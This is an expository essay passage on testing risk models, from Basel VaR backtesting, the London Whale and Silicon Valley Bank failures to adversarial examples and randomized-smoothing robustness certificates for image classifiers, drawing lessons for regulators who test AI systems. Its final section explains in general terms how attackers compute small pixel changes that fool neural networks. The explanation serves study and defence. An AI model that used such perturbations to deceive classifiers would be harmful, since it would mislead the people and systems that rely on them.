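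The Committee also had to decide what counts as a day's loss. VaR covers the positions a bank held the evening before, but the bank keeps trading and earning fees during the day. Fees can hide a loss that the model should have predicted, and new trades can cause a loss unrelated to the model. Banks therefore leave out fees and calculate two results, the actual one and a hypothetical one in which the previous evening's positions stay unchanged. They count the exceptions for each and use the larger number.

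If a bank cannot produce a result or a VaR for some day, that day counts as an exception too. AI regulators should copy this rule. Without it, a developer with gaps in its logs would look safer than one with complete records.

### How often the test gives the wrong answer

If exceptions on different days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(K = k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

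where p is the true chance of an exception on any one day. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are then 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck alone.

A model whose "99%" VaR covers only 98% of days produces five exceptions a year on average, twice as many as it should. With p at 0.02, the same sum gives this model a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The chances below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

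| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee writes in the same guidance that accepting green results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. This is reasonable for a model with 95% coverage, but hard to reconcile with the 43.9% figure. The harm may be modest. If results follow a bell curve, a VaR with 98% coverage is about 12% too low, and one with 97% coverage is about 19% too low. The shortfall can be larger if extreme days are more common than a bell curve implies.

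Moving the boundary would reduce one type of error but increase the other. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would reject 91.9% of accurate ones. The Committee therefore created the yellow zone, in which a supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting. The bank must also document and explain every exception.

More data would help, but a supervisor needs nearly seven years of daily results, or about 17 expected exceptions, to tell 99% coverage from 98% with both error rates below 5%. Few trading portfolios stay the same for that long, so the early results would describe a different portfolio. The Committee argued in 1996 that a limited test with clear rules was better than judgement alone. That argument is convincing as long as nobody takes a green result as proof that the model is right.

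### Failures rarer than one in a hundred

A 99% model gives supervisors two or three failures a year to learn from. Claims about AI systems often concern far rarer failures. Suppose a developer claims that its system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, and a regulator runs 250 independent trials. If the claim is true, the regulator has a 97.5% chance of seeing no errors (0.9999²⁵⁰). If the real rate is ten times higher, that chance is still 78% (0.999²⁵⁰).

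The power of the test depends on the expected number of failures. To expect 2.5 failures, as in the Basel test, the regulator needs 25,000 trials if the claimed failure rate is one in 10,000, and 2.5 million if it is one in a million. A system that fails twice as often as claimed would still pass about 44% of the time, much as in the Basel test.

Recognising failures is often harder than collecting enough cases, because a popular chatbot gets through 2.5 million conversations quickly but nobody checks every answer. If monitoring catches only half of the dangerous errors, a system with twice the claimed error rate will appear to meet the claim exactly. A regulator should therefore ask what share of errors the monitoring misses, which a developer can estimate by planting known errors and counting how many the monitoring catches.

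For a system that people use a few hundred times a year, counting failures cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. The developer has to support that claim with other evidence or make a weaker one.

### What happened in 2007 and 2008

As the financial crisis began in 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of seeing 25-standard-deviation events several days in a row. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* cites the remark and notes that on a bell curve, even an eight-standard-deviation loss should happen only once in several trillion years. Bad luck cannot explain several such days in a row, so the distribution in the model must have been wrong. Still, one executive's remark is much weaker evidence than a count of exceptions across the industry.

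A fairly ordinary change in markets can break a VaR model. If markets become twice as volatile, the earlier portfolio's VaR of $23.3 million is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days. A bank that did not update the model would have about 31 exceptions in a year and would reach the tenth, which puts it in the red zone, after about four months. A bank that estimates VaR from the past year's prices updates it only gradually, because most of those prices come from the calm period.

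Exceptions therefore tend to cluster, contrary to the independence assumption behind the error rates. A green result from a calm year is also weak evidence about a turbulent one. Some exceptions in a crisis may result from banks' deliberate underreporting of risk, which a study by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found to be more common when the financial system was under stress.

### What the Basel Committee changed

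In 2009 the Committee told banks to add a second VaR, calculated from a past period of severe market stress. It then worked for years on a larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it completed in 2019. The reform replaces VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital. The Committee defines expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

For the bell-curve portfolio, expected shortfall is $23.4 million, almost the same as the 99% VaR. For the trader who sells insurance with a $1 billion payout, VaR is zero but expected shortfall is $200 million, because the worst 2.5% of outcomes consists of a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion and a 2% chance of losing nothing.

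Expected shortfall still depends on the distribution in the model. If the true chance of a payout is 1%, the correct figure is $400 million. Expected shortfall is also harder to test than VaR, because checking an average of rare losses requires seeing many of them. The daily test therefore still counts exceptions to VaR, so banks don't directly test the figure that now determines their capital.

The reform also tests each trading desk separately. A desk must switch to a standard formula, which usually requires more capital, if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Each desk must also pass a new profit-and-loss attribution test.

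That test compares two of the bank's own systems, the detailed one traders use to price their positions and the simplified one used in the risk model. The bank calculates the day's profit or loss with each, using the previous evening's positions and the day's actual market movements. Suppose a desk owns one bond index and has sold another very similar one. If the risk model treats the two as identical, it gives a profit of zero every day, even when the gap between their prices changes. The traders' system includes the gains and losses from that gap, so the comparison shows that the risk model leaves them out.

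The bank compares the two series over 250 days in two ways. The first is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the days fall in the same order, from worst to best, in both series. The second is the largest difference, at any amount, between the shares of days on which each series is at or below that amount. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the difference is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the difference is above 0.12, the desk has to use the standard formula.

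Unlike the count of exceptions, the attribution test can find a missing risk before it causes a serious loss. AI developers who test a system in a simplified simulation could similarly run the same cases in the real setting and compare the results.

### A charge for what the model leaves out

Some assets trade too rarely for anyone to model their prices with confidence. Under the reform, a risk factor (any price or rate that affects the portfolio's value) can enter the model only if the bank finds enough real transactions, roughly 24 spread through the year or 100 in total. Supervisors also generally reject a factor if the bank set its parameters by judgement, and they may reject one if the model's inputs cannot reproduce the assets' actual prices.

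Factors that fail are "non-modellable". The bank removes them from expected shortfall and holds capital against them separately, based on a stress scenario for each:

capital = capital for factors in the model + charge for factors left out.

The second term is a charge for known gaps in the uncertainty set. It also gives the bank a reason to collect more data, because the bank can usually hold less capital against a factor that qualifies for the model.

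A bank may leave an exception caused by a non-modellable factor out of its count only if the charge was larger than the whole loss. The Committee gives the example of a desk that loses €1.5 million on a day when its VaR is €1 million. A charge of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded VaR, but the exception would still count.

A regulator could apply the same idea to AI without using money. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot might have few test results in Welsh. The developer could list this gap and refer Welsh-speaking patients to a nurse until it has more evidence, instead of claiming that the chatbot is safe in general. In both banking and AI, the weakness of this approach is that a firm can only provide for gaps it knows about.

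The charge applies only to desks that use internal models, and many banks have decided that the models are no longer worth the effort. In Canada and Switzerland, where the reform already applies, Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standard formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

In the United States the reform was still a proposal in 2026. The March 2026 version would make the standard formula the default and allow models only with supervisors' approval, desk by desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The agencies gave no date for it to take effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). ISDA, the derivatives trade body, estimates in *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) that capital would rise by about 89% if banks used the standard formula for everything, and by about 30% with the mix of models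 that supervisors currently approve. ISDA has an interest in high estimates, but the difference between the two figures suggests that models could still save banks a lot of capital.

The European Union postponed its version until January 2027, and Britain postponed the part on internal models until January 2028. The EU also granted temporary relief in June 2026, but Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that it did little to encourage the use of models. The European Commission is now preparing permanent changes. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably drop a discount for banks on the standard formula. A month earlier, Wilkes (2026) had reported in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected the reforms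 to increase the use of models only slightly.

Strict conditions can therefore lead firms to abandon a model. Bank supervisors can accept that because firms then use the standard formula instead. AI regulators usually have no such formula, and a developer who finds a guarantee too expensive to support may stop offering one.

### The London Whale: a breached limit and a new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost $6.2 billion on a single portfolio while using a faulty VaR model. The portfolio belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which mainly invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The portfolio consisted of credit default swaps and related contracts, in which one side pays a premium and the other pays out if certain companies default. The bank described it as protection against losses on its loans. The trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that the press nicknamed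 him the "London Whale".

In December 2011 the bank's chief executive and finance chief told the office to shrink the portfolio. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, write that the traders were also supposed to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance of profiting from bankruptcies. Iksil proposed buying more protection on risky companies and paying for it by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

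In January 2012 these positions took the office over its own VaR limit for four consecutive days, and over the bank's higher firm-wide limit as well. Under the bank's rules, a unit in breach had to start reducing its exposure at once unless it obtained a one-off approval. Risk staff routinely reported such breaches, but Senate investigators found that the bank largely ignored them or raised the limit, according to a summary quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence, and the risk staff lacked influence because they could not make anyone reduce the positions.

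The office responded to the breach by changing the model. Its analysts had concluded that the existing model was too conservative, and they may have been right. But the new model came from the same office, which needed a lower figure. The 2011 guidance on model risk warned that users seldom object to errors in their favour, and this office was quick to object to a model that put it over its limit. Because the office had this incentive from the start, the decision depended on outside reviewers.

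Those reviewers were under pressure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) includes among its exhibits an internal email from January 2012 with the advice to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR". Another email contained an estimate that the new model would reduce the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and a prediction that the "limit issues" would end the following Monday.

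The bank adopted the model that Monday, 30 January, while the office was still in breach. The emails don't prove that the reviewers gave in, but getting back under a limit is a bad reason to rush a validation. The reviewers' independence and influence both look weak. The Senate investigators also found that the bank should have obtained the OCC's approval but didn't, so its main supervisor had no chance to object beforehand.

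Zeissler and colleagues report that the office's VaR appeared to fall by half immediately, although the portfolio was no safer. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concerns that the model change may have left investors without adequate information about the bank's risks. An AI developer who changes a safety test can avoid this problem by publishing results from the old and new tests side by side for a while.

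### A sum in place of an average

JPMorgan's own task force later found several errors in the new model. The most significant was in a spreadsheet that calculated relative changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely companies are to default, and in correlations. Rik Green Investor Forum (2013) quotes the task force's explanation that the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The modeller intended

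change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2],

but the spreadsheet calculated

change = (new − old) / (new + old).

If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the first formula gives 9.5% and the second 4.8%. The second formula halved every change, so these rates looked half as volatile as they were, which would tend to reduce VaR. The error may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method.

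A colleague could have found this mistake by recalculating one number by hand. According to Rik Green Investor Forum, the employee who ran the model reported to the person who had created it, which gave the employee little incentive to look for mistakes. The blog also criticises the bank for treating an earlier error as a one-off instead of investigating further.

The task force also found wider weaknesses in the office. Its risk committee met infrequently, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions.

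Daily testing would have been slow to reveal the problem. If a VaR is half its proper size, losses exceed it on about 12% of days, the same rate as when volatility doubles. At that rate, a test of this portfolio alone, starting on 30 January, would have taken until late March to find five exceptions and until late May to find ten. The portfolio had already tripled in size by the end of March.

### Losses missing from the daily results

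Even that timetable depends on the traders having reported their daily results honestly. Dealers usually quote one price to buy a credit derivative and a higher one to sell it, and many firms use the midpoint to value their positions. As their losses grew, the traders began to value their largest positions at whichever end of that range was more favorable to them. Messages among the Senate exhibits contain two figures for the portfolio's loss on 10 April: $5.7 million and $394.7 million.

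A control group in the investment office reviewed the traders' valuations and raised no objection. Its members either failed to recognise the problem or did not press it. JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged the bank with misstating its results and lacking effective controls over valuations, and announced the settlement in *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013). Backtesting is only useful if someone other than the traders decides what the losses were. Similarly, an AI developer should not be the only judge of which outputs count as failures.

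The office did respect one limit, on how much it would lose if the gap between risky and safe interest rates widened by a tenth. The portfolio breached this limit on 22 March, and Ina Drew, the head of the office, stopped the trading as soon as she found out the next day. In January, the bank had responded to the VaR breach with a new model, so it is doubtful that a correct VaR would have prevented the losses unless someone with authority had acted on a breach, as Drew did in March.

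By then the positions were too large to sell quickly. The bank's task force found that the office had no limits on them by size, asset type or risk factor. According to an April email, the office's position in one index was $82.2 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of trading by the entire market. A one-day VaR covers only that day's loss, but the bank needed the rest of the year to get out. Other investors knew what it held and traded against it, which a model based on past prices could not reflect.

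On 13 April the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed the matter as a "tempest in a teapot", although the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion. In May Dimon acknowledged that the new VaR model had been inadequate, and the bank went back to the old one. The strategy lost $1.6 billion in the first quarter and $4.4 billion in the second, and its total losses reached $6.2 billion by December. The head of the OCC told Congress in June that the losses did not threaten the bank's solvency.

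JPMorgan Chase paid about $1.02 billion in penalties to five regulators in Britain and the United States. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) explains that the Federal Reserve imposed its share partly because the bank failed to properly tell its board and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses in risk management that managers had already identified. The board lacked the information it needed to challenge the investment office, although it had the authority to do so.

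## Bank stress tests and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike VaR, which describes ordinary bad days and comes with a probability, a supervisory stress test has no probability attached. The supervisor describes a disaster, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether each bank would still have enough capital. A pass is a conditional guarantee that the bank's capital will stay above the minimum if this scenario happens and the supervisor's models are right. The uncertainty set may contain only one path for the economy, so how much a pass means depends heavily on who chose that path and what they left out.

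### From a recession to a capital ratio

For its 2026 test of 32 large banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) imagined a global recession in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The banks supply data on their loans and other business, and the Federal Reserve feeds these into its own models, as the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) explains. The main result is

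CET1 ratio = common equity tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets.

Common equity tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. In risk-weighted assets, risky loans count more heavily than safe ones. At the end of 2025 the banks together had about $1.6 trillion of this capital for $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.8%.

The models turn the scenario into a loss rate for each type of loan. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, credit card loans lose 17.1% over nine quarters, or $203 billion of roughly $1.2 trillion in balances. Ordinary mortgages lose only 1.5%. The Federal Reserve then subtracts all the losses from the banks' revenue.

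| Nine quarters, 32 banks | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs | 719.0 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −634.7 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Trading losses and failed trading partners | −37.1 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Income before tax | 1.2 |

The banks roughly break even over the whole period, but in the first year their losses exceed their income. The combined ratio falls to 11.2% in the fourth quarter, a drop equivalent to about $200 billion of capital, and then recovers to 12.7%. First Citizens has the lowest ratio, 6.7%, down from 11.2%. It earns $6.5 billion but sets aside $14.5 billion for bad loans. The minimum is 4.5%, so every bank passes. Normally, a bank whose ratio falls further in the test must also hold a larger buffer of capital above the minimum.

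These figures depend on the recession and also on the Federal Reserve's assumption that a bank's assets stay broadly unchanged throughout. The Federal Reserve calculates trading losses from the positions banks held on 17 October 2025, and acknowledges that another date could have given different losses.

Interest rates also affect the results. The combined ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in 2026, less than the 1.8 points in 2025, although projected loan losses were higher. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* attribute an improvement of 0.5 points to net interest income (the interest banks earn minus the interest they pay). The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* attributes the good result to a higher floor under interest rates in the scenario, rather than to healthier loans. Without the extra interest income, the ratio would have fallen by about 2.1 points.

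### Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and it had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The bank invested much of the money in long-term bonds with little risk of default.

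Such bonds still lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth $100 when the market rate is 1.5%, but only about $76 when the market rate is 4.5%, because buyers can earn more elsewhere. A bank that holds the bond until it matures gets its $100 back, but it can only do that if depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell the bond early.

In the year before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate by 4.5 percentage points, the fastest rise since the 1980s, according to Good Morning America. By the end of 2022 the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth $15.1 billion less than their value in its accounts, Bloomberg Law reports. The bank had $13.7 billion of common equity tier 1 capital.

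On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review records that customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that managers expected over $100 billion more to leave the day after. The two amounts together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

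### The assumptions SVB changed

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One was the effect of a rate change on net interest income, generally over the next year. The other was economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities. For a small change in rates, Δr,

change in EVE ≈ −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × Δr,

where A and L are the values of assets and liabilities. The durations D_A and D_L are roughly the percentages by which those values fall when rates rise by one percentage point. Bonds have a known duration. Customers can withdraw most deposits whenever they like, so the bank has to assume how long the money will stay.

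A hypothetical bank illustrates how much this assumption matters. It has $100 billion of assets with a duration of 5, $92 billion of deposits with an assumed duration of 2, and $8 billion of equity. If rates rise by one point, its assets lose $5 billion in value and its deposit liabilities fall by $1.84 billion, so EVE drops by $3.16 billion, or 40%. If the bank assumes a deposit duration of 4, EVE drops by only $1.32 billion, or 17%. A bank with a 20% limit could therefore get back under it by changing the assumption, without selling any bonds.

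The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review, found that SVB's economic value of equity (EVE) had breached the bank's own limits for years. In April 2022 managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer. They relied on a consultant's study and in-house analysis, but the bank had little historical data, many of its deposits were new and its customers were unusual. The change brought EVE back within the limit, but rising rates soon pushed it out again. JPMorgan's investment office had dealt with a breach of its value-at-risk (VaR) limit in much the same way ten years earlier.

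The income measure's results were more welcome to managers, as they showed SVB gaining from higher rates, assuming the bank would not have to pay depositors much more. The board's statement of acceptable risk included only this measure, and only for a gradual one-point fall in rates. Between March and July 2022, the bank removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates. It did no backtesting, and by November supervisors had found that income was falling while the model predicted increases.

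SVB's liquidity tests, which compared the cash it could raise with the withdrawals it might face in a crisis, followed the same pattern. At the end of August 2022 the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need for a 30-day crisis. In October managers changed two assumptions. One change reduced the requirement by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. They also assumed that many withdrawals would come only after the first 30 days. If those came earlier, the bank could lose up to $27 billion more in that period. In March 2023 customers withdrew far more than $27 billion in one day.

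### What the supervisory test would have caught

SVB never took the Federal Reserve's stress test. Its assets exceeded the $100 billion threshold in 2021, but the rules allowed a long transition and tested banks of its size only every other year, so its first test was due in 2024. The Federal Reserve calculates that SVB would have taken its first test in 2020, and another every year after that, if Congress and the Federal Reserve had not relaxed the rules in 2018 and 2019.

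An earlier test would probably have missed the main risk. Bloomberg (2023) reported that, except in 2013 and 2015, the scenarios had almost always been recessions with falling inflation and plunging short-term interest rates. The 2022 and 2023 scenarios were similar, with short-term rates at or near zero in the recession. According to an AFP report carried by GMA Network, the 2022 test included nothing like the rate rise that the Federal Reserve then carried out. Lower rates raise the price of long-term bonds, so SVB's holdings of these bonds, its largest risk, would have appeared to make the bank safer.

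SVB could have passed a stress test with rising interest rates, because the test measured a capital ratio that let the bank leave out paper losses on its bonds. That ratio stood at 12.1% at the end of 2022. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to include losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, and the ratio would have been 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. Neither set of rules counted the $15.1 billion loss on the bonds it meant to keep. Subtracting that loss as well would have wiped out the remaining $11.8 billion of capital, or nearly all of it after tax relief.

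The test would not have caught the deposit run either, because it assumes that a bank's assets stay broadly unchanged for nine quarters, which rules out customers withdrawing most of their money in two days. Past runs would have been a poor guide to the speed. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual withdrew $19 billion over the 16 days before it failed, and even a run ten times faster would have drained only about $12 billion a day.

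The relaxed regime also exempted SVB from a separate liquidity rule, under which the bank would have had a shortfall of about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. Holding that much more in liquid assets would not have been enough to meet the withdrawals, but the shortfall might have forced the bank to act sooner. The older rules would also have required SVB to run its own capital tests, with scenarios suited to its risks. The Federal Reserve's review suggests that these tests may have helped the bank identify those risks. That is possible, but SVB already had an EVE measure that pointed to the problem, and its managers changed the measure.

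Supervisors had warnings too. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that an internal report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the highest paper losses relative to capital. Examiners had seen the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and still rated the bank satisfactory on interest-rate risk. Another test result might only have added to the 31 supervisory findings that were open when SVB failed.

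### Who should choose the scenario

A bank knows its own weak points best but has reasons to avoid testing them. SVB's board chose to test a fall in rates because it was worried about profits. A supervisor has less reason to choose a comfortable scenario, but one recession scenario cannot suit both a credit card lender and a bank for technology start-ups. If every bank takes the same test, it will also miss the same risks at all of them. The supervisor should therefore set a common scenario, and each bank should add others aimed at its own business, which the supervisor can reject if they are too easy.

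It is harder to decide whether to publish the scenarios and models beforehand. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced changes to the test, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a greater say. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and to invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on important model changes. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

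There is a strong case for publishing the Federal Reserve's stress test models when their results determine how much capital a bank must hold. A bank should be able to see how the Fed arrived at its requirement. The Fed's models can also contain mistakes, so they need effective challenge as much as any bank's models do. But most of the people with the time and money to comment work for banks and have little reason to report errors that favour banks, so a supervisor that publishes its models also needs reviewers with no stake in the result.

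The case for keeping the stress-test model secret is that banks could tailor their portfolios to a published one. Suppose two types of loan would both lose 10% in a recession, but the published model predicts 10% for one and 6% for the other. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first type to the second reduces its projected losses by $2 billion but is no safer. If many banks do this, they all end up holding the loans whose losses the model underestimates.

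Consultation also takes time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he argued that public consultation on the models would make the tests stagnate and that the freeze showed this was already happening.

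The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will seek comments every year and base capital buffers on the average of two years' results. The averaging starts in 2028, according to Bao (鲍) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that they would weaken the tests and the banks' resilience.

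The timing of the 2026 test suggests a partial solution. The test used banks' trading positions from a week before the Federal Reserve published the proposed scenarios on 24 October 2025, so no bank could rearrange those positions to suit the scenarios. It used loan balances from the end of December, which left banks some time to adjust their lending, but a bank cannot replace its loan book in two months. Published models are easier to exploit than published scenarios because their equations may stay in use for years. An AI regulator can likewise have a developer submit a fixed version of its system before anyone reveals the test questions.

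### Adding exploratory scenarios

After SVB failed, the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios to its 2024 stress tests, partly to examine interest-rate risk. These scenarios do not affect a bank's capital requirement, so supervisors can try unusual ones, and banks gain little by preparing for them. But adding a scenario does not fix flaws in the models that estimate its effects. Rising rates usually increase banks' net interest income (Publicnow, 2024). If the models also assume that depositors will not withdraw their money, a bank like SVB could appear to benefit from a scenario that would make it fail.

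Barr would go further and make the whole test non-binding, while raising minimum capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. This would remove much of banks' reason to game the test or sue over it. But banks might ignore results that have no consequences, as SVB did with the results of its own tests, so non-binding tests make sense only if supervisors are willing to act on a bad result.

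The September reforms include a small step towards several binding scenarios. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This is better than using one shock, but the test still covers only shocks that the supervisor has thought of.

### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the tester first defines failure, such as running out of capital or cash, and then searches for the events that would cause it. If the deposits of the hypothetical bank above have a duration of 2, the bank loses $3.16 billion of its $8 billion of equity for each point that rates rise, so a rise of about 2.5 points would wipe out its equity. If the deposits have a duration of 4, it would take a rise of about 6 points. A rise of 4.5 points would therefore ruin the bank under the first assumption but not under the second. This leads the tester to ask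 how long depositors will stay, a question that SVB's managers handled badly.

Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, carry out a similar search for a whole network of banks that owe each other money and hold some of the same assets. Instead of choosing a scenario, they let every price move by up to ε in either direction and look for the combination that does the most damage. The largest ε at which no bank can default is

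ε* = the smallest value of rᵢ / sᵢ across the banks.

Here rᵢ is what bank i would have left after paying all its debts if every other bank paid in full, and sᵢ is the most the bank can lose per unit of price movement.

Suppose bank A can lose $6 billion before it runs out of money, and it holds $60 billion of bonds and $40 billion of shares. Its worst case is that both fall, and it runs out of money when they fall by 6%. Bank B can lose $4 billion. It holds $20 billion of bonds and has bet $30 billion against shares, so its worst case is that bonds fall while shares rise, and it runs out of money when each moves by 8%. No bank in the network therefore defaults as long as no price moves by more than 6%. A supervisor who tested only a general crash would miss B's weakness, because B makes money when bonds and shares fall together.

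Beyond 6%, A may be unable to pay B in full, and B may then fail to pay others. Calafiore and colleagues measure the damage as the total that banks fail to pay each other and calculate how the worst case grows with ε. While ε is small, a mixture of two shocks never does more damage than the worse of the two, so checking the most extreme combinations is enough. This stops being true once a shock could leave some bank unable to cover its debts outside the network, even with the money it receives from other banks. The worst-case loss can then jump after a tiny increase in ε, so a supervisor cannot safely estimate the damage from a severe shock by scaling up the results of a mild one.

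The search covers every combination of price changes within the limit, including ones nobody would have thought to write down. However, it varies only prices and keeps the banks' other cash flows fixed. It could therefore find a dangerous holding of bonds, but not customers withdrawing $40 billion in a day, unless someone first added withdrawals to the model.

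## Robustness certificates for image classifiers

The search for the worst shock to a network of banks closely resembles how security researchers test image classifiers. They let every pixel change slightly and look for a combination of changes that makes the classifier give a different label. For many neural networks such a combination exists, and a person cannot tell the altered image from the original.

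### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described the problem independently in 2013. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score of a wrong label. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly to raise that score and repeats the calculation. Developers use much the same technique to train networks.

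*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that image changes that fool a classifier take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A classifier can therefore work well on noisy photographs for years and fail as soon as somebody attacks it.

Adversarial training, one of the most successful practical defences, adds adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. This makes a network harder to fool, but developers can measure the improvement only against attacks they know. Many other defences did well in their first tests and then failed against stronger or better-tuned attacks.

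A certificate doesn't have this weakness, but proving one exactly for a large network takes too much computing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) instead certifies a different classifier, built from the original network by adding noise and taking a vote. Others had already proposed this method, but their proofs gave smaller guarantees than it could support.

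### From votes to a radius

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each. The noise in every colour value follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Run the original network on the copies and count the labels. The most common label is the new classifier's answer.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this label.
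4. If p is above one half, report the label with a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, that has a share p of the curve below it. R is a distance between images. To measure it, one squares the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root.

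Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change smaller than the radius can give the image a different label.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud still covers the same ground as the old one. The votes therefore cannot change much. For the worst network that fits the observed votes, the probability of "cat" falls to

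Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, this is 63% at a distance of 1 and exactly 50% at 1.16, where "cat" loses its majority. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

### Why more computing adds little

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1, because the next copy might get a different label. If all n copies agree and the procedure may be wrong with probability α, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this limits the radius as follows.

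| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

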